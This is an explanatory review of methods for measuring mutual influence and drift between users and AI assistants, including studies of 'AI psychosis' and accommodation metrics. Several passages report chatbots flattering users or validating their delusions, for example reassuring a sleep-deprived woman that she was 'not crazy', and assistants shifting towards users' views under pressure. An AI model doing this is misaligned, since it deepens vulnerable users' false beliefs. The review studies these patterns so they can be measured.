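# Measuring mutual influence between users and AI assistants over long conversations

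## Why drift in a conversation is hard to attribute

Mutual influence is the process by which a user and an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, change each other's views, mood or wording as they talk. Over hours or days of conversation, a user may grow surer of an opinion, and the assistant's replies may shift towards that opinion or away from the manner its developer intended. Anyone evaluating such a conversation wants to know which side changed, what caused the change, and how much of it would have happened anyway.

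Most research has studied influence in only one direction. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) objected in *Beyond One-Way Influence* that studies of persuasion by chatbots treat the model as acting and the person as reacting, although people also shape what the model writes.

### How each side carries the past forward

In this field, a turn is one message from either side, and an exchange is a user message and the reply to it.

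An assistant's memory of a conversation works very differently from a user's. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model receives the entire conversation history each time it replies. It also receives any system prompt (standing instructions from the company or the user) and, in some products, passages from an external memory store. From this text it computes probabilities for the next word or word fragment, picks one, and repeats until the reply is complete. Chatting doesn't change the model's internal parameters, so within a chat the assistant's "memory" is the text itself. If someone deletes a message from the transcript before the next reply, it no longer directly affects the assistant, though traces of it may survive in the messages that followed.

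The assistant's side of the drift is unusually easy to study because researchers can ask a model the same question with and without earlier context. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, comparing a model's answers *y* to a question *x* asked on its own and after accumulated context *c*. They write a shift as a change from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c). The model is the same both times, so the added text accounts for any difference beyond the ordinary randomness of its answers.

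Users start a conversation with existing beliefs and forget some of what the assistant wrote. Between messages, they may also sleep badly, argue with a relative or read the news. The transcript records only what they type, so it is hard to tell whether the assistant caused a change in their views.

### What counts as drift

Drift is a lasting change over a conversation in a measured property of one side's messages or beliefs, such as its stance on a question, its persona, or its endorsement of a false belief. A single sarcastic reply is not drift if the next reply returns to the earlier tone. For the assistant, drift describes a change in output, whether or not it has any inner conviction.

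Researchers have turned the idea into scores in several ways. *SPASM* (2026), a paper on simulating conversations between stable characters, compares a model's answers to fixed questions, such as what motivates it at this stage of its life, with its first answers to them. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that encodes the meaning of a text, and computes

drift at turn *t* = 1 − cos(answer at turn *t*, first answer),

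which is 0 when the two embeddings point the same way and grows as they diverge. *Drift No More?* (2025) takes a different yardstick, the divergence at each turn between the model under test and a reference model, so that a change which both models show equally does not count as drift. Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, a conceptual paper without measurements, reserves the term for replies that depend less and less on the user's current message and more on the accumulated history.

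The two numerical scores measure how much drift occurred but not what caused it. A *SPASM* score of 0.3 at turn 20 could result from the user arguing the model out of its character or from the model drifting as it built on its own earlier answers.

### Four paths and the causes outside them

Influence in a two-sided conversation can take four paths. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) named each path as it applies to delusional beliefs, but the scheme fits any property that an evaluator can score for both the user and the assistant.

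| Path | Name in Mehta and colleagues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User to assistant | Belief mirroring | The user insists that colleagues are plotting, and the next reply treats the plot as real |
| Assistant to user | Belief reinforcement | The reply calls the suspicion well founded, and the user grows surer of it |
| User to user | Belief entrenchment | Having written the accusation down once, the user repeats it more firmly |
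| Assistant to assistant | Self-consistency maintenance | An early reply mentions "the plot", and later replies keep building on the phrase |

The first two are cross-influence, where one side's earlier messages or state affect the other side's later ones. The last two are self-influence, where they affect that same side's later ones. Psychologists who study couples call cross-influence a partner effect and self-influence an actor effect.

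The assistant's influence on itself is the least intuitive of the four. According to Yao, every reply contains some inference about what the user wants, and that inference stays in the context, where the model draws on it for the next reply. In Yao's example, a tired user keeps refusing to finish a report. The assistant has already written many messages linking the report to the user's job, and it keeps treating each refusal as a request for an easier way to finish.

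The user and the assistant can both shift because of a common cause outside their messages, such as the topic or an event in the user's life. A document they both read can also be a common cause, even though it appears in the transcript, because neither of them wrote it. If a user pastes in a long political article and both then sound more conservative, the article may have influenced each of them separately. Geng and colleagues showed that reading alone can change a model's answers. Grok 4, a model from 2025, changed 27.2% of its answers to political questions after reading texts, without anyone arguing the case to it.

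### Why before-and-after scores do not settle it

Suppose that on a stance scale from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly for), a user starts at +2 and an assistant at −2, a gap of 4. After an hour of conversation, the gap is 2.4. At least four different histories could have produced the smaller gap.

| What happened | User ends at | Assistant ends at | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the assistant moved, 40% of the way | +2 | −0.4 | 2.4 |
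| Only the user moved, 40% of the way | +0.4 | −2 | 2.4 |
| Each moved 20% of the way | +1.2 | −1.2 | 2.4 |
| The user became more extreme and the assistant followed | +3 | +0.6 | 2.4 |

An evaluator who reports only that the two sides "converged" does not distinguish between a pliable assistant, a persuaded user, a compromise and a user on the way to an extreme. Scoring each side separately solves this part of the problem. Jiang and colleagues did so with 266 people, some of whom debated controversial topics with a chatbot while others read a fixed statement. The gap in stance narrowed because the chatbot moved substantially towards the participants' opinions, which hardly changed.

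The score for one side of the conversation can be ambiguous in the same way. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) tracked how strongly a model's internal activity expressed one value, such as self-direction, minus how strongly it expressed an opposing one, such as security. The paper acknowledges that a change in this difference does not show whether one value rose, the other fell, or both changed.

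### The side that moved and the side that caused it

Separate scores for the user and the assistant show which side's measured position changed (the mover), but not which side's messages caused the change (the source). These are often different sides. If a user presses an assistant for twenty turns until it gives in, the assistant is the mover and the user is the source. A paper may call this shift "model-driven" because the model's position changed, and readers will then think the model caused it. The terms "user-driven" and "model-driven" are clearer if they refer only to the source, which makes the shift in this example user-driven.

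Attributing drift to a source means claiming that the conversation would have gone differently without it. In the earlier example, the assistant went from −2 to −0.4 while the user stayed at +2. The user may have moved it 40% of the way across the gap. Alternatively, the assistant may have opened with an exaggerated stance that loses 80% of its initial strength over an hour with any user, which also gives −2 × 0.2 = −0.4. The before-and-after scores fit both explanations equally well. The explanations differ only in what would have happened in another conversation. With a neutral user at 0, a 40% shift towards the user would leave the assistant at −1.2, while fading would again leave it at −0.4.

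Liscio and colleagues ran ten-turn conversations between assistants and a simulated user, a language model instructed to play the user. When only the simulated user was instructed to favour a value, the assistant tended to shift towards that value. But some assistants also drifted when neither side had such an instruction. One of them, Qwen3-14B, expressed self-direction strongly in its first reply, but by its last reply its score had fallen by 0.87 points on their standardised scale. An evaluator who had seen only a conversation with a security-minded user might have attributed the whole decline to that user.

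Drift is also hard to attribute because each message can be shaped by earlier ones. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a model's internal activity strayed from its default helpful character during conversations with simulated users. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in the change from one reply to the next. The assistant is the one that moved, and these figures make the user's latest message a strong candidate for the source. But Lu and colleagues add that this message itself depends on the conversation so far. A user who writes something despairing at turn 9 may be answering what the assistant wrote at turn 8. The topic could also be a common cause. Each simulated user had one from the start, and some conversations were about code while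 others resembled therapy, so part of the prediction may reflect the topic more than the influence of one message on the next.

### Two accounts of the same conversations

Attribution is most important, and most disputed, when users develop delusions during long chats, a pattern the press calls "AI psychosis". There are two competing explanations for it.

Dohnány and colleagues proposed the mutual-amplification hypothesis in 2025 and published the final version in *Nature Mental Health* in March 2026. They describe a loop in which a user voices a suspicion and the assistant, which training on human ratings has tilted towards agreement, validates it. The user, who like most people gives extra weight to confirming information, becomes more certain and writes with more certainty. That message joins the transcript and shapes the assistant's next reply. The result resembles *folie à deux*, a psychiatric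 condition in which two people share and reinforce one delusion. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of the proposal speculative, and they tested it in a simulation where language models played both the user and the assistant.

The rival explanation is that the user would have followed much the same course whatever the assistant wrote. Carlbring and Andersson (2025) give historical support for this in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*. In earlier decades, patients believed that radio or television was sending them personal messages, and delusions involving chatbots continue that pattern. On this view, a technology can supply the theme of a delusion without causing the illness. But they also write, "Books and films do not converse," and allow that interactivity may change the risk.

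*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports a case from San Francisco that offers evidence both for and against the chatbot as the cause of a user's delusions. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis became convinced, during a sleepless night with ChatGPT, that her dead brother had left a digital version of himself for her to find. The chatbot first warned her that it could not replace him, but later reassured her that she was not crazy. She had gone 36 hours without proper sleep and was taking a prescription stimulant, and either might have set off an episode without a chatbot. Three months later, after she had stopped antipsychotic medication, resumed the stimulant and again slept little, the delusions returned, this time largely without the chatbot's encouragement.

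Pierre and colleagues read the second episode as support for the possibility that chatbots are "more coincidental than causal", but they concluded from the logs of the first that the chatbot had clearly helped the delusions to form. The second episode is weaker evidence for the rival account than it seems, since the woman already had the belief from the first and may have needed only a bad week to return to it. Neither of these papers defends the strongest form of the rival account outright, so it is perhaps better treated as the null hypothesis against which to test any claim of amplification.

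Medical records do little to decide between the two accounts. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients at one American centre and found 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. Raters classed the chatbot as an amplifier of existing symptoms in 18 cases, as the object of the delusion in 6, and as a catalyst, which sets off symptoms in a previously healthy person, in 3. But calling the chatbot an amplifier is a causal judgement, and the raters made it from clinicians' notes, without the chat logs. Bergson and colleagues accept that their design cannot establish causation. Catalyst cases would be the strongest evidence against the rival account, but a researcher who helped develop the typology calls that role very hard to prove in Harvard University's *What to make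 of AI psychosis* (2026).

The accounts do make different predictions, though fewer than one might expect.

| Observation | If amplification is mutual | If the user would have followed the same course |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides endorse the belief more and more | Expected | Expected, since the assistant echoes the user |
| The user's earlier messages help to predict the assistant's later ones | Expected | Expected |
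| The assistant's earlier messages help to predict the user's later ones, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predict | Expected | Not expected, unless a common cause is at work |
| A different reply at the same point changes what the user later believes | Expected | Little or no change |

A transcript in which both parties escalate together, like those printed in newspapers, therefore fits both accounts equally well. The result also depends on what researchers measure. If the assistant changes what a user's delusion is about but not how firmly the user holds it, the influence will appear in a measure of content but not in one of conviction.

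The third row is the strongest comparison that chat logs allow. Mehta and colleagues made it using logs from 19 people who had experienced delusions, and the data favoured a model that includes the path from assistant to user. They describe such dependence over time as necessary but not sufficient for a causal effect. They judged it unethical to run the experiment in the fourth row, which would mean steering people into or out of delusions.

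The third row could mislead. Suppose a user stops sleeping on Monday, and that night their messages turn odd in ways the scoring misses. The assistant's replies depend on every word of those messages, and they repeat the oddness more openly. On Tuesday the user states a delusion outright. Monday's replies then predict Tuesday's messages better than the user's own scored history does, even if the lack of sleep caused the whole sequence.

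## Scoring both sides on the same scale, turn by turn

In the example of the user who stops sleeping, the mistake begins with the scoring, because the labels don't capture what changed in Monday's messages. To estimate influence, an evaluator needs to score the same property on both sides at every turn. Scores from only the start and end of a conversation can't show whether the user's view changed before or after the assistant's. If an evaluator scores the user's certainty but the assistant's warmth, a rise in both does not show that a belief passed between them.

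### Five ways to score a turn

| Method | Scores the user | Scores the assistant | Works on an old chat log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human coders read each message | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A language model labels each message | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The user reports their own view at intervals | Yes | No | No |
| The evaluator asks the model for its stance | No | Yes | If the same model is still available |
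| The evaluator reads the model's internal activations | No | Yes | If the model's weights are available |

Human coding is slow, and coders miss cases. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what short texts reveal about their speakers, compared routine human labels with an expert's later corrections. The coders' precision (the share of their positive labels that were right) was above 0.9 for eight of nine labels, but their recall (the share of real cases they found) was often about 0.5. The comparison used texts on which the coders and a language model had disagreed, so coders probably miss fewer cases in ordinary text.

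A language model can label hundreds of thousands of messages, but it can make systematic errors. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, tested this on 1.25 million news comments that human raters had labelled. Among comments the raters considered harmless, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word "you" as toxic, and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. People address each other more often deep in a thread, so the model's labels showed toxicity rising with depth, while the human labels showed a slight fall. Yue and Vance did not find this bias in chatbot dialogues, but any feature that becomes more common as a conversation goes on could mislead a labeller in the same way.

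Both methods score text, which may not reflect what the user believes. A user who writes a delusional message may be joking, testing the assistant or writing fiction. A user who is certain that colleagues are plotting against them may also spend ten messages asking about train times. If the evaluator scores those ten messages as free of delusion, the change of subject will look like a recovery.

Self-reports measure belief more directly, but they depend on the user noticing a change and being willing to admit it. Asking can also affect later answers, since someone who has rated their certainty at 9 out of 10 may feel bound to that rating.

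Asking the model questions avoids that problem. The evaluator can copy the conversation up to any turn, ask the question in the copy, and then discard the copy, leaving the real conversation unchanged. If the user answers the same question on the same scale, the two sides' answers can be compared directly. However, an assistant may deny the plot when asked directly but still write replies that assume it is real, and the user sees only the replies.

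### A codebook for delusional conversations

The most detailed scheme for scoring both sides comes from Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They worked with 391,562 messages from the same 19 people whose logs Mehta and colleagues used. After reading the logs, they drafted 53 codes and cut them to 28, revising the definitions wherever human and model labels disagreed.

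Each code applies to one side only, but five pairs of codes measure the same thing on both sides: endorsing a delusion, metaphysical themes, treating the chatbot as sentient, romantic interest and platonic affinity. The other codes can't be used to compare the two sides directly. For example, the codebook covers flattery only by the chatbot and loneliness only in the user. A message counts as endorsing a delusion if it shows apparently genuine belief in something impossible or extremely implausible. The definition excludes fiction, jokes and common beliefs such as astrology.

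A Gemini 3 model read each message with the three before it and scored how closely the message matched each code, from 0 to 10. Moore and colleagues counted scores of 7 or more as positive for most codes, and 9 or more for the rest. They checked 560 messages by hand, 20 per code. Half were messages the model had flagged, and half were chosen at random. The model agreed with the human majority at a kappa of .566, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human raters agreed with one another only slightly more, at .613.

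Accuracy varied widely between codes. The model's kappa with the human majority was .90 for users expressing isolation and .03 for chatbots expressing platonic affinity. Mehta and colleagues, who fitted their influence model to the two delusion codes, give these figures for them:

| | Chatbot messages | User messages |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | .75 | .67 |
| Recall | .82 | .80 |
| Agreement among human raters (kappa) | .60 | .53 |
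| Share of messages labelled positive | 28.6% | 15.3% |

The moderate human agreement limits how accurate any labeller can be, because accuracy here means matching the majority of three people who often disagreed. Role-play is especially hard to separate from belief. One participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character. Probably no coder could identify the message where the fiction stopped.

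### Reading the assistant's activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In principle, they could reveal a change that the wording of a reply conceals. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, turned them into scores for six traits, including empathy and sycophancy. For each trait, they averaged a model's activations while it expressed the trait, then subtracted the average while it expressed the opposite. The result is a direction *v*. The score at a given turn is

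*s* = (*a* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖²,

where *a* is the activation at the end of the user's message, just before the reply begins. A score of 0.5 means that the activation extends half the length of *v* in the trait's direction. When the researchers used instructions written to produce each trait at levels from 1 to 10, the scores followed the intended level closely (R² of at least 0.90 for every trait).

They then tested whether seeing the scores helps people judge a chatbot. Each of 246 participants had two ten-minute chats with chatbots built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and rated the six traits before and after each chat. Nobody saw scores in the first chat. In the second, one group again saw none, another saw a fixed chart of the chatbot's starting profile, and the rest saw a chart that updated after every message and showed the drift.

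The researchers measured error as the typical gap between a participant's ratings and the activation scores, both on a scale from −1 to 1. Without a chart, chatting increased the error from 0.57 to 0.63 for a standard assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for a role-playing one. Seeing either chart reduced the error by 0.36 standard deviations compared with no chart, and the error was 0.32 standard deviations lower with the updating chart than with the fixed one. People who never saw a chart became more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot, although they had not become more accurate.

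These gains are modest, and they depend on treating the activation score as the right answer. Karny and colleagues argue that participants could not simply copy the chart, because they had to judge the whole conversation. Still, the people who did better had seen the numbers used to mark them. One participant called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the maximum empathy rating, while its activation score averaged −0.38. This counts as a large error in the study, but the replies did read as supportive, and the user's own reading may better predict the chatbot's effect on that user. The score also comes from the end of the user's message, so it may partly reflect the user's tone, which would mix the two sides that an evaluator is trying to separate.

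A direction's meaning can also change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Google's Gemma 3 that separated true from false answers to yes/no questions. When they replayed a conversation about machine consciousness to the model, the direction still separated answers to general questions correctly, but it reversed for questions on the conversation's topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences. A falling "factuality" score could therefore mean that the assistant has drifted or that the direction no longer tracks factuality. Evaluators can check by testing the direction at several turns with questions whose answers they know. Some of these must be about the conversation's topic, since general questions would not have revealed the reversal.

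### What mislabelling costs

Labelling errors distort the estimate of how many user messages are delusional. Out of 1,000 user messages, the model labels 153 as delusional. Its precision is .67, so about 103 of those really are. Its recall is .80, so those 103 are 80% of all the delusional messages, and the true number is about 128, or 12.8%. The other 50 flagged messages are among the 872 ordinary ones, a false-positive rate of 5.8%.

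Now suppose that users endorse a delusion in 20% of messages after one kind of reply and in 10% after another. The labels would show 20.6% and 13.2%. In general,

labelled difference = (recall − false-positive rate) × true difference,

which here is (0.80 − 0.058) × 10 = 7.4 points. A real 10-point difference loses about a quarter of its size.

This calculation assumes that the accuracy figures hold in the full data, which is uncertain because they rest on 20 user messages. The model had flagged 12 of these as delusional. The human majority confirmed 8 of them and judged 2 of the 8 unflagged messages delusional. Unflagged messages make up 84.7% of the full data but only 40% of this sample, so the recall figure gives misses too little weight. For recall to be .80 in the full data, only about 3% of unflagged messages could be delusional. If the true share were 2 in 8, recall would be about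 a third, and a 10-point difference would be measured as 2.5 points. Eight messages are far too few to establish either figure. Moore and colleagues recommend using the labels only for broad statistics or to select messages for human review.

The calculation also assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to the other side's messages. Yue and Vance proved that errors unrelated to a message's place in the conversation only shrink effects of this kind, but errors that vary with the conversation's structure can create or reverse them. High overall agreement does little to prevent this. In their data, a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 could produce estimates anywhere from a fall of 1.30 points to a rise of 1.65 points in toxicity per level of reply depth. Correcting the result with average error rates, such as by dividing 7.4 by 0.74, does not help either. That correction more than doubled the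 false rise from Claude Haiku's labels.

TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) point out in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* that even random errors can inflate an effect as well as shrink it when a model has several predictors. This can affect estimates of cross-influence, which use both sides' earlier messages as predictors, as in the example of the user who stops sleeping.

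A better remedy is to have people label a random sample of messages and use those labels to correct the influence estimate itself. According to *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), one such method, design-based supervised learning, stays valid however biased the model's labels are. It requires only that every message has a known, non-zero chance of being chosen for human labelling. In Yue and Vance's data, 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out the false rise. Evaluators should also keep the model's probabilities for each label, because *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that reducing them to a single label can affect the precision of the corrected estimate.

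### When the labeller reads the other side's messages

Labellers often need context. A message such as "Yes, that's exactly what they're doing" means little without the reply before it. But if that reply was delusional, it may make the labeller more likely to flag the user's message, whatever the user meant. The assistant will then appear to have influenced the user even if it had no effect.

Suppose that 12.8% of user messages are delusional regardless of what the assistant wrote, and that recall is always .80, but that the false-positive rate is 3.5% after an ordinary reply and 11.5% after a delusional one. Then 13.3% of user messages would be labeled delusional after ordinary replies and 20.3% after delusional ones. This 7-point gap comes entirely from the difference in false-positive rates, yet it is nearly as large as the 7.4 points produced by a real 10-point effect. If 28.6% of replies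 are delusional, the overall share of flagged user messages is still 15.3%, with the same precision and recall as before, so a standard validation would not detect the problem.

Context can also push estimates the other way. Yue and Vance measured how much likelier a toxic reply was after a toxic comment than after a harmless one. Showing raters the earlier comment lowered this ratio for every language model but raised it from 2.48 to 3.36 for humans.

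Estimates of self-influence could also be too high, because neighbouring messages share much of their context. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, found that labels in 202 conversations tended to persist from one turn to the next, with median correlations of .35, .31 and .16 for three labels. Some of this persistence is genuine, but the shared context could add to it.

To test for leakage, an evaluator can label the same user messages alone, with the real preceding reply, and with an ordinary or delusional reply in its place. Only the context differs, so any systematic change in the labels comes from it. Human raters can then judge whether the context clarified the message or biased the label.

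An evaluator can check the finished labels with a placebo test, as Yue and Vance did for toxicity. Human raters read the user messages without seeing the assistant's replies. The evaluator then takes the messages they judged non-delusional and compares how often the model flagged them after delusional replies and after ordinary ones. The two rates should match, because the raters found no delusions in these messages. In the example above, they would differ by 8 points.

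### Short messages and long replies

If a message is labelled positive whenever any part of it endorses a delusion, longer messages have more chances to qualify. If each sentence independently had a 3% chance of triggering the label, a two-sentence user message would be positive 5.9% of the time and a twenty-sentence reply 45.6%. The chatbots' higher rate in the donated logs, 28.6% against 15.3% for users, may therefore partly reflect the length of their replies. Labellers may also add bias. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) notes that language models used as annotators tend to favour longer and more detailed options.

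Evaluators can check for this by splitting the assistant's replies into passages about as long as the user's messages and scoring each one. If the gap between the two sides shrinks sharply, length caused much of it. Evaluators can also have the labeller score the same passage twice, attributed once to the user and once to the assistant. If "They are watching you because of your discovery" scores 8 as the assistant's sentence and 5 as the user's, the labeller is not scoring both sides on the same scale.

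An evaluator needs a common scale to tell whether the user or the assistant changed more. On separate scales, a one-point change in the user's score may not equal a one-point change in the assistant's. The evaluator can still follow each side's changes over time, provided that side's messages stay about the same length.

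## Directional measures of who adapts to whom

After an evaluator has scored both sides at every turn, the simplest test for influence is whether one side's messages vary with what the other side has just written. Linguists have long applied this test to wording, and they call it accommodation or convergence when speakers pick up each other's words or habits, such as how often they use "I" or "not". Many studies of mutual adaptation between users and assistants start with words because they are easy to count, but the same measures work for any label, including endorsement of a delusion.

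### Asymmetric convergence

A common measure compares how often speaker B shows a feature right after speaker A has shown it with how often B shows it overall:

convergence of B towards A = P(B shows it | A just did) − P(B shows it).

Suppose a user writes "not" in 30% of messages overall, but in 38% of those that follow a reply containing "not". The user's score is the difference, .08. Swapping the roles gives the assistant's score. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2011), in *Chameleons in imagined conversations*, used this measure to show that film characters echo each other's function words, the small grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "not". They preferred it to correlation, which would lower a character's score for using an article after another character said only "What?".

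Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, applied the measure to WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The conversations had 2 to 10 exchanges, and the models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far older than today's assistants. Blevins scored nine kinds of function word and the 100 most frequent nouns, keeping only nouns with a synonym where possible, so that repeating one reflects a choice. These are the average scores in English:

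| Who adapts to whom | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to the user | .068 | .442 |
| The user to ChatGPT | .035 | .141 |
| People to each other in everyday dialogues | .036 | .132 |
| People to each other in technical-support chats | .020 to .022 | .103 to .104 |

In all eight languages that Blevins studied, ChatGPT's average adaptation scores were about two to three times the users' for function words and three to four times for nouns. Blevins concludes that the models adapt far more than people do, while users adapt to ChatGPT much as they would to another person.

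The scores mostly stayed flat as conversations went on. Of 32 trends (two sides, two kinds of word, eight languages), 22 were not significant, 4 were upward and 6 were downward. But a flat score does not rule out drift. If an assistant moves a little towards the user with every reply, the two grow steadily more alike while the score stays the same, as Blevins points out. An assistant could also echo each message and then return to its usual style, which would give a high score without any drift.

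### How long replies distort the score

The score depends on how common the feature is in the other side's messages. A little algebra turns the formula into

convergence = P(A lacks the feature) × [P(B shows it | A did) − P(B shows it | A did not)].

The term in brackets is what most people would mean by adaptation. The factor in front shrinks it, most of all when A nearly always shows the feature. The assistant's long replies contain almost every common function word, so the factor mainly lowers the user's score.

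Suppose a feature appears in 40% of user messages and 90% of replies, and that each side is 10 percentage points more likely to use it when the previous message contains it. Each side's score is that 0.1 difference multiplied by the share of the other side's messages that lack the feature, so the model scores 0.6 × 0.1 = .06 and the user scores 0.1 × 0.1 = .01. The model appears to adapt six times as much as the user, even though they adapt equally. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee themselves noted that a feature's frequency could affect the score in this way.

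The correction could reverse a result. For articles, Blevins reports .041 for ChatGPT and .028 for users. Blevins does not report how often articles appear, but if they appeared in 60% of user messages and 95% of replies (invented rates), the differences in brackets would be about .10 for ChatGPT and .56 for users. The .56 would still be a poor estimate of influence, because a reply without a single article is probably unusual, such as a block of code, and the user's next message may be unusual for the same reason.

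Base rates explain little of the gap for nouns, because most messages on both sides lack any given noun. Topic and length could explain more of it. In a hypothetical collection, one conversation in ten is about a game, and neither side pays attention to the other's wording. In those conversations, the user writes "game" in 20% of messages, and the assistant, whose messages are longer, in 60%. Neither uses it in other conversations. Across the whole collection, the assistant uses "game" in 6% of replies, but in 60% of replies to a message that contains it, so its score is .60 − .06 = .54. The user's score is .20 − .02 = .18. The assistant appears to adapt three times as much as the user, the ratio Blevins found, although neither has adapted to the other.

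*Chameleons in imagined conversations* and its predecessor, *Mark My Words! Linguistic Style Accommodation in Social Media* (2011), avoid this problem by computing the score separately for each pair of speakers, which requires many messages per pair. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee discarded pairs with fewer than ten examples of a relevant case, and almost no conversation of 2 to 10 exchanges would have that many. Blevins averaged over all turns in the sample, without correcting for message length or base rates.

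Utterance length can confound these measures. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Understanding Confounding Effects in Linguistic Coordination*, re-examined 51,498 utterances from the US Supreme Court. They measured how well a feature in one utterance predicts the same feature in the response, then repeated the calculation with the response's length held fixed. The scores for impersonal pronouns, articles and auxiliary verbs fell by factors of about five to seven. Lawyers had seemed to adapt to judges more than judges did to lawyers, which earlier work had interpreted as a sign of status. The way each side matched the length of the other's utterances could explain almost all of that difference.

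The same problem weakens the claim that users treat ChatGPT like a person. Blevins's totals give an average of about 430 tokens (roughly, words) per exchange in the English ChatGPT conversations, but only 28 in the everyday dialogues and 40 in the support chats. Because the exchanges differ so much in length, similar scores may not mean that people behaved similarly.

### Comparing with random partners

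Another approach is to compare each message with one that could not have influenced it. In *Who Accommodates Whom?*, Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) used 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o from a later version of WildChat, each with at least five exchanges. For every message, they calculated the share of words in ten categories, such as first-person pronouns and hedges. They measured how closely these shares matched those of the other side's preceding message and those of a random message from another conversation. The difference between the two is the adaptation gap.

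The gap averaged .068 for the model and .037 for users. These figures are almost identical to Blevins's only by coincidence, since they are differences in cosine similarity and his are differences in probability. The model's gap was .171 in its first reply, then settled at about .068 and stayed there. An evaluator who treats the first reply as the assistant's starting point will therefore miss its largest adjustment.

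The user's gap is harder to interpret because similarity has no direction. A user who never changes will still resemble the preceding reply if the assistant wrote it in the user's style. Chen and colleagues raise this problem and address it by measuring both sides. Their design shows that the model's gap is larger, but not how much of the user's .037 comes from the assistant matching the user's style.

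The change over time is better evidence of users adapting, since their gap widened by about .004 per exchange while the model's stayed level. But it widened only for "I" and "you" words, and clearly only in conversations that fitted none of the topic categories, a group that includes role-play. As a role-play develops, the genre may determine how both sides use "I" and "you", and Chen and colleagues did not match the random partners for topic. They used word rates, which limits the effect of message length, but did not adjust for it further. Rates are also unstable in short messages, and half of the users' messages had 18 tokens or fewer.

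The choice of baseline determines which explanations an evaluator can rule out.

| Baseline | Rules out | Can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A message from a random other conversation | Similarity between users and assistants in general | Topic, genre, and the user's own style coming back |
| A message of similar length from another conversation on the same topic | Most effects of topic and length as well | The user's own style coming back |
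| The same conversation with one side's messages shuffled | Topic, and each side's usual style | Gradual changes on both sides |

Gao and colleagues used the third baseline. In the Supreme Court data, some adaptation remained after they held length fixed, but it disappeared when they shuffled the responses, so it depended on the order of the messages. The test was inconclusive on their second dataset, discussions between Wikipedia editors. They warn that shuffling also destroys any trend over time, so the test cannot distinguish one speaker influencing the other from both changing in parallel.

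Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, designed a test that comes closer to measuring drift. They took grammatical constructions from the second half of a conversation and checked whether the partner had used them in the first half. They then repeated the check against an unrelated conversation, controlling for how common each construction was and how many different ones the speaker had used. When two copies of GPT-4o talked to each other, always on the same topic, the odds of a match were about 22% higher within a conversation than between conversations, compared with 26% higher for people talking on the telephone. Kandra and colleagues rejected WildChat for this kind of analysis because each user gives different instructions, which makes the conversations hard to compare. The same objection applies to the results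 of Blevins and of Chen and colleagues.

There is still fairly strong evidence that models adapt. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) reports an experiment in which models replaced one speaker's turns in existing human dialogues. The researchers compared each model's text with what the person had originally written at that point, so both were responding to the same conversation. The models often adapted more than the person had, though larger models and those trained to follow instructions did so less.

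The evidence that users adapt is weaker. *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned people a friendly or a direct chatbot for a short navigation task and found little sign that they adopted its style, apart from a few features. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) cites a study of spoken dialogue in which people matched a partner's sentence structure less when they believed the partner was artificial. Style may also be a poor guide to opinion. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, an analysis of 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong, found convergence in meaning about 77% of the time but divergence in language about 57% of the time.

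A user's convergence score can also rise because the assistant repeats the user's own habits. Users scored .081 on negations such as "not", while people talking to each other scored close to zero. Blevins suggests that ChatGPT's own very high score, .213, may explain this. Suppose a user keeps correcting the assistant and writes "not" in message after message. If the assistant repeats the word, each new "not" from the user follows a reply that contains one. To rule this out, an evaluator has to account for the user's earlier messages.

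### Semantic transfer entropy

Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, propose a measure that does take them into account, and that needs no list of features. It uses a language model to estimate how much easier one speaker's words are to predict when the other speaker's messages are available. For a conversation between X and Y, the semantic transfer entropy from Y to X is the average of

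log₂ p(X's message | earlier messages by X and Y) − log₂ p(X's message | earlier messages by X),

divided by the number of tokens in X's message. The unit is bits per token. If a word has a probability of 1/8 with Y's messages and 1/16 without them, Y's messages contribute 1 bit.

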